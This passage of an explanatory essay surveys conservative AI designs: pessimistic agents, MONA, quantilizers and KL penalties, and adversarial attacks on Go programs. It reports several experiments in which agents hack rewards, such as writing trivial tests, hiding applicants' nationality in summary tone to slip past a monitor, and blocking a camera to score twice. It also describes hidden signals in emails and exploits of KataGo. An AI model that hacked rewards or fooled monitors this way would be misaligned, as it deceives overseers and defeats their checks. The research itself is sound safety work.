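| New drug | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Standard drug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

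An agent that maximized expected value would choose the new drug. At β = 0.85, model A's weight is not enough on its own, so the pessimistic agent keeps both A and B, whose weights add up to 0.9. Across these two models, the new drug's worst result is 0.2, against 0.5 for the standard drug, so the agent refuses the new drug. At β = 0.5, the agent keeps only model A and chooses the new drug. Its choice changes at β = 0.6.

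The rule ignores how bad the outcome would be under a discarded model. At β = 0.85 the agent discards model C, and would do so even if the drug killed everyone who took it in that model. A designer who fears an unlikely disaster therefore has to set β very high, which makes the agent equally cautious about unlikely disappointments. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in simpler settings, where the extreme pessimism of always planning for the worst case did more harm than good.

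The agent can still adopt the new drug if the mentor tries it first. Suppose β = 0.85 and the agent knows that the mentor would prescribe the drug. The agent draws model A with probability 0.6. Under that model, the mentor's result of 0.9 is 0.4 higher than the agent's worst case of 0.5. If the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it is below 0.4 a fifth of the time, so the agent hands 12% of its decisions to the mentor. Suppose also that the values are chances of recovery, and that the mentor gives the drug to one patient, who recovers. The agent's weights on the three models become 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Model A's weight alone now exceeds β, so the agent prescribes the drug without the mentor from then on.

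If the mentor would always prescribe the standard drug, the agent doesn't ask the mentor, because the mentor's result is 0.5 in every model and never beats the agent's worst case. The agent keeps prescribing the standard drug and collects no evidence about the new one, even if the new one is much better.

### What the theorems guarantee

Two of the three main results Cohen and Hutter prove are that, in the limit of infinite time, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Both results hold with probability 1, but they require that the true world is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never drop below some fixed positive amount.

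The third result, a safety guarantee called the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, applies to any event E that has never happened. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never be the first to cause E, though the mentor might. The designers don't have to list the events they fear, or even be able to describe them. The theorem also assumes that the agent's world-models include every model a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, and that a program can tell, within related limits, whether a given history and action amount to E.

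The proof uses a "doom model" that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can lower the doom model's weight relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the doom model stays in the set of models the agent keeps. Any policy that causes E at the next step then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either finds a better policy or defers to the mentor.

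The probability that the guarantee holds for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the doom model's initial weight. (The paper writes w as the true model's weight times a constant that depends on E.) If w is one in a thousand, 99% confidence requires β = 0.99999. At β = 0.99 the bound is below zero and promises nothing. Letting the mentor act alone for a long time first would help, because it concentrates weight on the truth and on the doom models that copy it.

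Nobody can run this agent on a realistic problem, because it would have to weigh an enormous or infinite set of world-models and plan using all of them. Cohen and Hutter say it is tractable only when the set of models is very simple. The performance results are also consistent with the agent doing worse than its mentor for any finite length of time.

The arguments about how far the agent can surpass its mentor are mostly informal. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to use any pattern that the evidence makes 99% certain, and they think people overlook many such patterns. Their only proof that the agent surpasses its mentor is for a toy case in which the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½. For any β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

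The coin example also shows a gap in the safety result. An observer who watches the choices will eventually become 99% sure that they don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. This seems to break a precedent, but the theorem limits only who takes the last step. If β is close to 1, the toss that brings the observer to 99% is probably one of the mentor's own. The agent can therefore set things up so that an ordinary action by the mentor completes an event that the mentor alone would probably never have caused.

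### Does the guarantee rule out a cure?

The theorem applies to an unprecedented event E whether E is good or bad, so designers don't need to define "bad". It also applies to discoveries, because the first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as the first catastrophe of some kind. What the theorem rules out depends on how one describes the event.

Records make it easy to check whether the agent is giving a patient a compound that nobody has received before. The matching doom model is simple, and priors of this kind usually give simple models more weight, so a high β will stop the agent from giving the first dose. Laboratory evidence can't change this, because the doom model correctly predicts every test on cells and animals and differs from the truth only once a patient takes the drug. At a lower β, the agent may drop the doom model and give the drug because the evidence is good, but it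 then has no guarantee against first-time disasters that are equally simple to describe.

It is much harder for a program to recognize the event "the agent does something that will eventually cure the disease." The program would have to predict the course of the illness at the moment of the action. If that takes more computation than the theorem allows, the guarantee doesn't apply. The agent might find a cure by a route that no simple description marks as new, and it might start an epidemic the same way.

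The guarantee also covers only one event at a time, with a β that depends on the event. Every action is unprecedented under some description (nobody has prescribed aspirin at this exact second before, for example), so an agent that respected every precedent at once would have to leave every decision to the mentor. The proof requires a doom model's weight to stay above 1 − β. Since all the weights add up to 1, the proof can use fewer than 100 doom models at a time when β = 0.99. But one of those models can be very broad. It could, for example, predict zero reward for any compound outside an approved list. That model would work as an output envelope, and even one true cure outside the list would count as a violation.

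The mentor may still take actions that the agent avoids, though no theorem guarantees that those actions are safe. The mentor also has to think of the cure without help, because the agent defers without sharing its idea. A doctor never learns which compound the agent would have tried if it had been less pessimistic. Flagging is better in this respect because the user sees the unusual step. The agent also defers less often over time, so the mentor has fewer opportunities to set new precedents.

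A designer can shift the boundary by choosing a different mentor. Cohen and Hutter show that as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would have had no chance of taking, again provided that such actions are easy enough to recognize. If the mentor is a doctor who often writes to colleagues to suggest untested drugs but never gives them to patients, the agent has a precedent only for suggesting them. It could still report an unfamiliar claim while avoiding the corresponding action. The theorem itself does not distinguish between writing a letter and giving an injection.

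### MONA: rewarding steps that an overseer can foresee

Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally, that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. The agent's past experience fits both a model in which reward tracks the operator's satisfaction and one in which reward is whatever number someone types. Seizing the keyboard would increase reward only under the second model, so an agent that keeps both models and assumes the worst leaves the keyboard alone.

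Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tackled a similar problem in *MONA* by changing how an agent trains rather than what it believes. They were concerned with reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps that raise the reward only in combination, such as disabling a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have caught. These hacks are hard for people to spot because the early steps may look harmless or make no sense.

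In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the step with the highest total of immediate and later rewards. If disabling a sensor leads to more reward ten steps later, training reinforces it, whether or not anybody understands why it worked. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the later rewards. Each step is worth only

immediate reward + approval,

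where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that each look promising to the overseer. If it stumbles on a clever plan whose opening step seems pointless, training does nothing to reinforce that step.

Conservative designs can block good plans too. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to get from MONA, because it relied on foresight that surprised people. They point out that AlphaGo's reward was reliable, since the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that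 nobody understands is either a discovery or an exploit, and people may be unable to tell which.

### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests the researchers had held back.

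The second task was to judge invented loan applications. The model summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the researchers' data, nationality predicted the correct decision 100% of the time and cash flow only 70%. Correct decisions scored +1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored well above that. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A second model checked the summaries for references to nationality but detected almost none, and its average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. MONA scored about 0.4. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance collapsed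 and MONA's stayed the same.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4 × 4 grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera detects the box and ends the episode. An agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for double the reward, while an agent trained with MONA learned to push in one box and stop.

MONA's lower scores in these experiments were no real loss. The reward it gave up on the loan task, as much as 0.6 per decision, came entirely from using information the model was supposed to ignore. But the researchers designed all three tasks so that the strategy the overseer failed to foresee was a bad one. None contains a Move 37, an unforeseen strategy better than the intended one. The experiments are therefore good evidence that MONA prevents some reward hacks, but they don't measure how many discoveries it would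 prevent.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after the agent's step. MONA can outperform the expert because it picks the best step at every point. However, this form of approval values each step as if the expert were going to finish the task, so a step gets no credit for a payoff that depends on a follow-up the expert would never make. Many discoveries need several unfamiliar steps in a row.

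### Where the approval comes from

The overseer can widen the range of plans that MONA will learn. Recognizing a good plan is easier than thinking of one, so an overseer can approve steps that it would not have come up with. The agent can explain a step before the overseer rates it. The overseer can also consult a prediction market or commission a research project, since training can wait for the answer. These methods let in more unfamiliar plans, but they also create new risks. An agent that explains itself may learn to be persuasive rather than right. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high reward and lead the overseer to approve the hack.

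The overseer can't use the most convincing evidence, the actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval in the loan task on the decision that a separate, fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hack came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy. So approval has to depend on whether a step seems good beforehand. Yet for a new drug or an unexplained attack on a cipher, the result of a trial may be the only good evidence. People can still run trials on whatever the finished agent proposes, but the agent will have learned to propose only things that looked good without a trial.

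*MONA*'s main results also assume an overseer with reasonable foresight. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing it with a learned one, a pair of simple classifiers that estimated from past episodes whether a step belonged to intended behaviour or to a hack. The best result appears below, next to the figures for ordinary training and for MONA with ideal approval:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
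|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it also failed at the task about 88% of the time. Heath warns that an agent too incompetent to do the task may also be too incompetent to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Training was also short, with 1,536 steps for this run compared with about a million in the original study, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training might bring back competence, hacking or both. The first two rows use data that the original team released, so they confirm its figures but are not a new replication.

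For the 99.9% result, the researchers computed the ideal approval from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, so the overseer knew the answer before training began. This shows that MONA can teach an agent what its overseer knows, but tasks whose answers the overseer doesn't know are probably closer to the learned case, where the approval is a guess.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, a model could write code that looks up each test's expected output. MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't pursue a long-term hack for reasons other than reward, such as goals it picked up earlier in training. For future systems, Farquhar and colleagues still prefer MONA to penalizing an agent for moving away from a baseline policy, because distance from a baseline has no direct connection to danger. They advised against using MONA on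 the systems of early 2025, because the harm from reward hacking was still limited and developers could usually detect it and fix the reward. They expect the tradeoff to shift in MONA's favor once agents can hide their hacks or do serious damage before anyone notices.

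## How far above human performance can a quantilizer go?

A quantilizer ties distance from a baseline to danger, a connection that Farquhar and colleagues found missing. It starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human expert, would choose each action. It then picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution. Jessica Taylor introduced the design in *Quantilizers* (2016) and proved that it limits expected harm, including harm that nobody has thought of. But the limit loosens as q shrinks, and a quantilizer needs a small q to do much better than people.

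### The definition and the bound

Suppose a charity asks an AI system to raise money, and the base distribution describes what human fundraisers would do:

| Plan | Human probability | Money raised | Chance at q = 0.1 | Chance at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send letters | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold a dinner | 30% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a rich donor | 8% | 5 | 80% | 0 |
| Run a lottery | 1.9% | 8 | 19% | 90% |
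| Forge cheques | 0.1% | 100 | 1% | 10% |

A quantilizer sorts the plans by score and keeps them from the top down until their human probabilities add up to q. If the last plan would take the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. The quantilizer then divides each probability it kept by q, so that they add up to 1. At q = 0.01, it keeps all of the forgery's 0.1 percentage points but only 0.9 of the lottery's 1.9. An optimizer, which always takes the best-scoring plan, would forge cheques every time. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the fundraisers.

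Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The slice can hold at most all of an action's probability, and the rescaling divides that by q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

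*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the same figures: the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If forgery is the only harmful plan in the example, expected harm rises by the full factor, because forgery is also the highest-scoring plan.

Taylor also showed that no other design gets a higher expected score under this kind of limit. If a policy gives some action a probability above D(a)/q, it breaks the bound when that action is the only harmful one. A policy that keeps to the bound whatever the harm is must therefore keep every action's probability at or below this cap. The policy with the highest expected score under these caps fills them from the top-scoring action down, which is what a quantilizer does.

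### What the bound takes for granted

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. In this example, human fundraisers forge cheques one time in a thousand, so a quantilizer with q = 0.001 forges them every time.

Bounding a quantilizer's risk requires knowing roughly how rare catastrophic actions are, but not recognizing them in advance. If a million recorded human decisions include no catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. The bound then allows a catastrophe in up to 0.03% of decisions at q = 0.01, and up to 3% at q = 0.0001. Justifying a smaller q takes a longer record, and no record, however long, is very reassuring about catastrophes that would have ended it. If the base distribution never takes an action, the quantilizer won't take it at any q, because zero divided by q is zero.

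Averages can also hide harm. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose ordinary business decisions sometimes do great damage through long chains of events, and about as often do great good, so the effects balance out when people make them. A quantilizer's score may not measure either effect. Under the bound, the quantilizer could multiply the damage by up to 1/q, with no guarantee of preserving the good.

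How far a quantilizer can exceed human performance also depends on whose behaviour is modelled. A very accurate predictor of one doctor might assign 99.9% probability to a single prescription. A 0.01-quantilizer could then choose anything else at most 10% of the time, however much better the alternatives were. A distribution over the prescriptions of thousands of doctors leaves more room for improvement, but it also includes those of the worst doctors.

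### Move 37

AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol is an unusually exact example of a good action that people rarely take. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* confirms that this was AlphaGo's estimate of how often a human player would make the move. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee's Move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, so people occasionally find such moves.

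At q = 0.01, a quantilizer with this base distribution plays Move 37 at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1% of the time. It plays the move every time only if q is 0.0001 or less and the move ranks first. The table also gives a rough measure of overall performance, assuming that the scores of human actions are accurate and normally distributed.

| q | Harm bound | Average score, in standard deviations above the human mean | Highest possible chance of Move 37 |
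|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × base harm | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 10 × | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 × | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 × | 3.37 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 × | 3.96 | 100% |

A 0.01-quantilizer is already much better than a typical human, because it always performs at a level the human reaches only about one time in a hundred. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.0001 improves performance by only about 1.3 standard deviations, while the harm bound grows another hundredfold. Lowering q would be more worthwhile in a field where a few actions are worth vastly more than the rest, as may be true of scientific research.

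AlphaGo also used the probability that a human would play each move, but this didn't limit which moves it could choose. Bailey explains in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's estimated value must have been very high to outweigh the very low probability of a human playing it. A high enough estimate could therefore lead AlphaGo to choose any legal move, whereas a quantilizer with a fixed q uses only the ranking of actions, not how much better the best one is.

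This freedom carried little risk in Go, where the worst outcome is a lost game. In medicine, suppose doctors make a fatal error with one patient in 100,000. A quantilizer that reliably chose a treatment only one doctor in 10,000 would pick could make such errors with up to one patient in ten. The actual rate might be far lower, but the theorem would not rule out a rate that high.

### Proofs and other long outputs

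A single Go move is a short output, but a proof might be 1,000 words long. If the base distribution gives each successive word a probability of one half, the whole proof has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. A quantilizer certain to write exactly that proof would have a meaningless harm bound.

Many wordings express the same proof, and a theorem may have several proofs, so a quantilizer's chance of success depends on the total probability p of all correct proofs, not the probability of any one text. If the score is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else, a quantilizer succeeds with probability p/q when p is less than q, and always succeeds otherwise. To be sure of proving a theorem that mathematicians would prove in one attempt in a million, it needs q = 10⁻⁶. Such a small q may still be workable for a claim that people will check before relying on it, since the base harm of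 writing down a failed proof is close to zero.

Proofs that need several unlikely ideas are the difficult case. If a proof needs five ideas and a mathematician has a 1% chance of having each one when needed, then p = 10⁻¹⁰. A real mathematician would keep the first good idea and build on it, which raises the odds at the next step. A base distribution over ten-year research projects would include this effect, unlike one over single attempts.

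A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N samples from the base distribution and keeping the best. An action can be chosen only if it is sampled, so its chance of being chosen is at most N × D(a), the same cap as for q = 1/N. Finding rare actions this way can take a lot of computation. With 10,000 samples of human-like moves, Move 37 appears at least once only 63% of the time, and a proof with p = 10⁻¹⁰ would take about ten billion samples on average.

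### Choices that add up

An agent usually makes many choices, and the bound multiplies if the agent quantilizes each one separately. Suppose an assistant writes 40 emails and in each picks between two equally common wordings. At q = ½ it can always pick the wording it scores higher, which makes each email at most twice as likely as if a human wrote it. But a particular sequence of 40 choices becomes up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely. If the wordings together spell out instructions to an accomplice, the emails are harmful only in combination, and no single one looks unusual.

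Quantilizing each decision separately is much safer when the harms add up. If each of 40 prescriptions can hurt only its own patient, and earlier choices don't change the later cases, the expected total harm is at most 1/q times the human total. But the designer has to know that the harms are separate, and quantilizers were supposed to make that sort of knowledge about harm unnecessary.

Alternatively, a quantilizer can treat the entire sequence as one action and quantilize once. The bound stays at 1/q, but the improvement is spread over all the choices. In a game of 100 moves, a 0.01-quantilizer over whole games plays one of the best 1% of human games. One that quantilizes each move separately picks from the top 1% of moves every time, and its bound is 100¹⁰⁰. Playing like AlphaGo for a whole match is therefore much further from the base distribution than playing Move 37 once.

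### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short message?

The same limit can be expressed in bits. A numbered list of 5/q independent samples from the base distribution almost certainly includes one from the best fraction q. An optimizer that picks a sample by number therefore needs about log₂(1/q) bits, plus two or three more, to do as well as a quantilizer. The log₂(1/q) term is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 13.3 bits for q = 0.0001, both less than two characters of ordinary text.

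Critics have used this to argue that quantilizing adds nothing to the older, unpopular idea of letting a powerful optimizer send only a very short message. Short messages can be dangerous, since a few words can tell someone to run a dangerous program. The argument also works in reverse under some base distributions. Suppose the distribution gives each strategy the probability that a random computer program would produce it. Any strategy produced by an n-bit program then has a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q slightly below that performs as well as the best n-bit program, and the best short program might well be one that builds an unrestricted optimizer.

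However, people don't act like random programs. "Build a maximizer and do what it recommends" is a short instruction, but human fundraisers almost never follow it. MIRI makes the same point about delegation, arguing that a quantilizer will seldom hand over to a maximizer if its base distribution makes doing so very unlikely. Fourteen bits of selection among human plans are therefore less dangerous than fourteen bits among arbitrary programs. The objection is right about how much selection a quantilizer performs, but the danger of that selection depends on the base distribution. Much of the objection applies again when the base distribution comes from a machine that has learned to imitate people.

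### When quantilizing beats imitation and optimization

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares quantilizing with its two extremes, copying people and maximizing the score. An action's true value is U + I, where U is the score the designer wrote down and I is the value of everything the designer left out. The human demonstrations are "k-adequate" if I averages at least −k across them. Under this condition, people may forget to mention a kind of harm, but they don't do much of it themselves.

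The best strategy depends on how far I can go in either direction:

| What the score leaves out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| May be very bad, but is good only up to a limit | Quantilizing |
| May be very good, but is bad only down to a limit | Optimizing or imitating |
| May be very good or very bad, without limit | Imitating |

If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true value averages at least E(U) − k/q, where E(U) is its average score and k is the average unscored harm in what people already do. With normally distributed scores and k = 0.01, this guarantee is 1.65 standard deviations above the human mean score at q = 0.1. It peaks at about 1.94 near q = 0.025, then falls to 1.67 at q = 0.01, −6.6 at q = 0.001 and −96 at q = 0.0001, the value Move 37 requires. If k is 1, the best q is about 0.8, which only improves the guarantee from −1 at q = 1 to −0.9.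 How far above human performance a quantilizer can safely go therefore depends mostly on k.

Optimizing offers no guarantee of safety when hidden harm is unlimited, since the top-scoring action may be the one that carries it. Adding a bonus for imitation doesn't fix this. Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that an agent maximizing a weighted sum of the score and the bonus still tends to settle on one action, which may carry all the hidden harm.

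Quantilizing fails in the third case because, if I has no upper limit, rare, enormous benefits can offset common harms and make the demonstrations look adequate on average. A quantilizer that leaves out the beneficial actions keeps the harms. Carey thinks this case is the right model for a fully general autonomous system, whose actions could do vast good or vast harm. For narrower tasks, quantilizing might work under three conditions that leave little room for radical discoveries: being slightly better than a human is enough, the designer has either scored or demonstrated everything important, and the system does not make unseen benefits rarer.

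Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, though the aim was to travel far without falling. In another, a car scored points for being far to the right, even though it was meant to finish quickly. The third was a pinball game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points forever. For each task, Carey trained a network to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human attempts and compared it with a network that imitated all the attempts and an agent that maximized the score.

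The maximizers exploited the flaw in all three tasks: the robot leaned over and fell, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on every task, but they beat plain imitation only at hopping, where the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied, and quantilizing didn't improve on imitation there. A shortage of data may be the reason, since Carey had 380 human pinball games and the best 1% of those is about four. A quantilizer with a small q needs many demonstrations, and they also have to be safe.

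### Closeness to a learned imitator

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Developers of language models use a related safeguard. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further for reward while penalizing divergence from the original model. They usually measure this in nats with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's outputs y, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to y.

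With a penalty of β per nat, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where R is the reward. If β = 0.1, an output with a reward of 1 gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over an output with a reward of 0. An output that the old model would never produce stays impossible.

A KL limit is weaker than a quantilizer's cap, though, because it restricts only the average log probability ratio between the policy and its base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer diverges from its base distribution by at most ln(100) = 4.6 nats, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to at most one in ten million. Another policy under the same KL limit could take that action about 25% of the time. Playing Move 37 with certainty requires a divergence of ln(10,000) = 9.2 nats.

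More seriously, the old model only approximates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to an imitator and still be extremely far from the humans the imitator copies. If people never take some action but a cautious imitator gives it a small probability, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people.

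They then prove a result about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the human behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The result applies to any event E that has never happened, such as the first time a certain kind of message arrives. For each hypothesis about the human, the imitator also considers a variant that agrees with it until E and afterwards maximizes the agent's reward. As with Cohen and Hutter's doom model, no data from before E can distinguish the two. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, its weight stays at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Once E happens, the agent can switch to maximizing reward, which adds about Δ bits in total to its divergence from the imitator, however long it goes on acting.

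With Δ = 20, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million, even if no human would do it. This variant makes an agent less cautious, the opposite of the doom model's effect. If a quantilizer is built on this imitator, its bound still holds relative to the imitator, but the imitator's expected harm may be much higher than a human's. At q = 2⁻²⁰, the reward-maximizing variant could fill the entire slice.

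More training data helps very little. As the data grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest one that hasn't takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a chat of 256 tokens (word fragments), and Mixtral played the student. A second program rated how positive the student's replies were, and the rating was the agent's reward. The agent's base distribution was Mixtral's own prediction of the teacher's words. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from that base distribution at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

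The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the rating program gives an empty reply a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on its first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies, and so more rewards, into the chat.

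Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a troubled student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget seemed to allow. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teacher above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Lengthening the chats without raising the total budget did not make empty replies rarer at 10 nats, and made them more frequent at 20. A low average divergence per token therefore does not ensure that the agent stays close to human behaviour, because one early change can redirect everything after it.

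The test supports the claim that a small departure from an imitator is enough to produce simple, inhuman behaviour. It doesn't show that reward-maximizing behaviour in general is simple enough to be reached this way, and the behaviour it found, an insulting silence, was far from catastrophic. Mixtral is also far weaker than the models of 2026. A better imitator would presumably assign silence a more realistic probability, but a better optimizer would find more ways to exploit any remaining errors.

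Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which is related to the pessimistic agent. It keeps several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. If one of these models is correct, an agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the human. The imitator asks for help with the leftover probability, and these requests become rare over time.

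Nobody yet has a practical way to build this imitator for a large language model. The imitator would also make discoveries harder, because a single plausible model in which no human plays Move 37 would be enough to rule out the move. Cohen and colleagues accept this and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" instead of the best possible performance.

### What people learned from Go programs

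Go also shows that unfamiliar moves can be valuable once people have seen them. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of human players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two percentage points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

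A natural experiment suggests that the programs, rather than better training in general, were responsible for the improvement. Players in the Korean army had no access to the programs and, unlike their peers, did not improve significantly. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found that players' moves also became more novel, and that more novelty was associated with better decisions after the programs arrived. Some of this was surely imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites Shin's group for the view that the programs also improved players' own reasoning.

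A quantilizer with a moderate q would have shown people few of these moves. But once players adopt a move, it becomes more probable in human play. If one player in a hundred would now choose a move that one in 10,000 used to choose, a 0.01-quantilizer trained on current games can play it every time with the same harm bound. Some person or program still has to play the move first. Go may also be a favourable case, since any player can test a new move in an evening. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine discoveries shaping how people solve problems.

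### What Go programs fail to see

The same programs have a weakness that a beginner can learn to exploit or avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This opponent loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

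Its trick is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo fails to detect that the whole group is about to die. Human experts have learned the trick and used it, unaided, to beat several superhuman programs. Beating KataGo at ordinary Go is very different. Lantz's *go lives* recounts that the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone handicap when he won a match against KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. A Chinese newspaper report on the second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values the handicap at about 17 points and adds that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

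Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added trap positions to its training, and the researchers tested the result. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. Both defences worked against the attacks used to build them, and both failed against new ones:

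| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, relative to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on trap positions | Variant of the ring trick | 92% | 8% |
| Training on trap positions | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Variant of the ring trick | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Another variant of the ring trick | 81% | 5% |

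The defended program lost less often with more thinking time, but the attacker from the third row still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never learn about positions it doesn't create. To a human, the variants in the table are nearly the same and no harder to defend against.

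A quantilizer based on human moves would have some protection here. Suppose that 90% of players would save the ring at the critical moment, but KataGo wrongly ranks saving it last. An optimizer that follows this ranking always loses the ring. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses it at most 0.1/0.5 = 20% of the time, but one with q = 0.1 or below may lose it every time. However, with q = 0.5 the quantilizer would play Move 37 at most once in 5,000 games that reached that position. A designer who wants both moves would have to know when to trust the score over the humans, and the designer can't tell from KataGo's own estimates when it is about to lose the ring.

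## Can scalable oversight make unfamiliar answers checkable?

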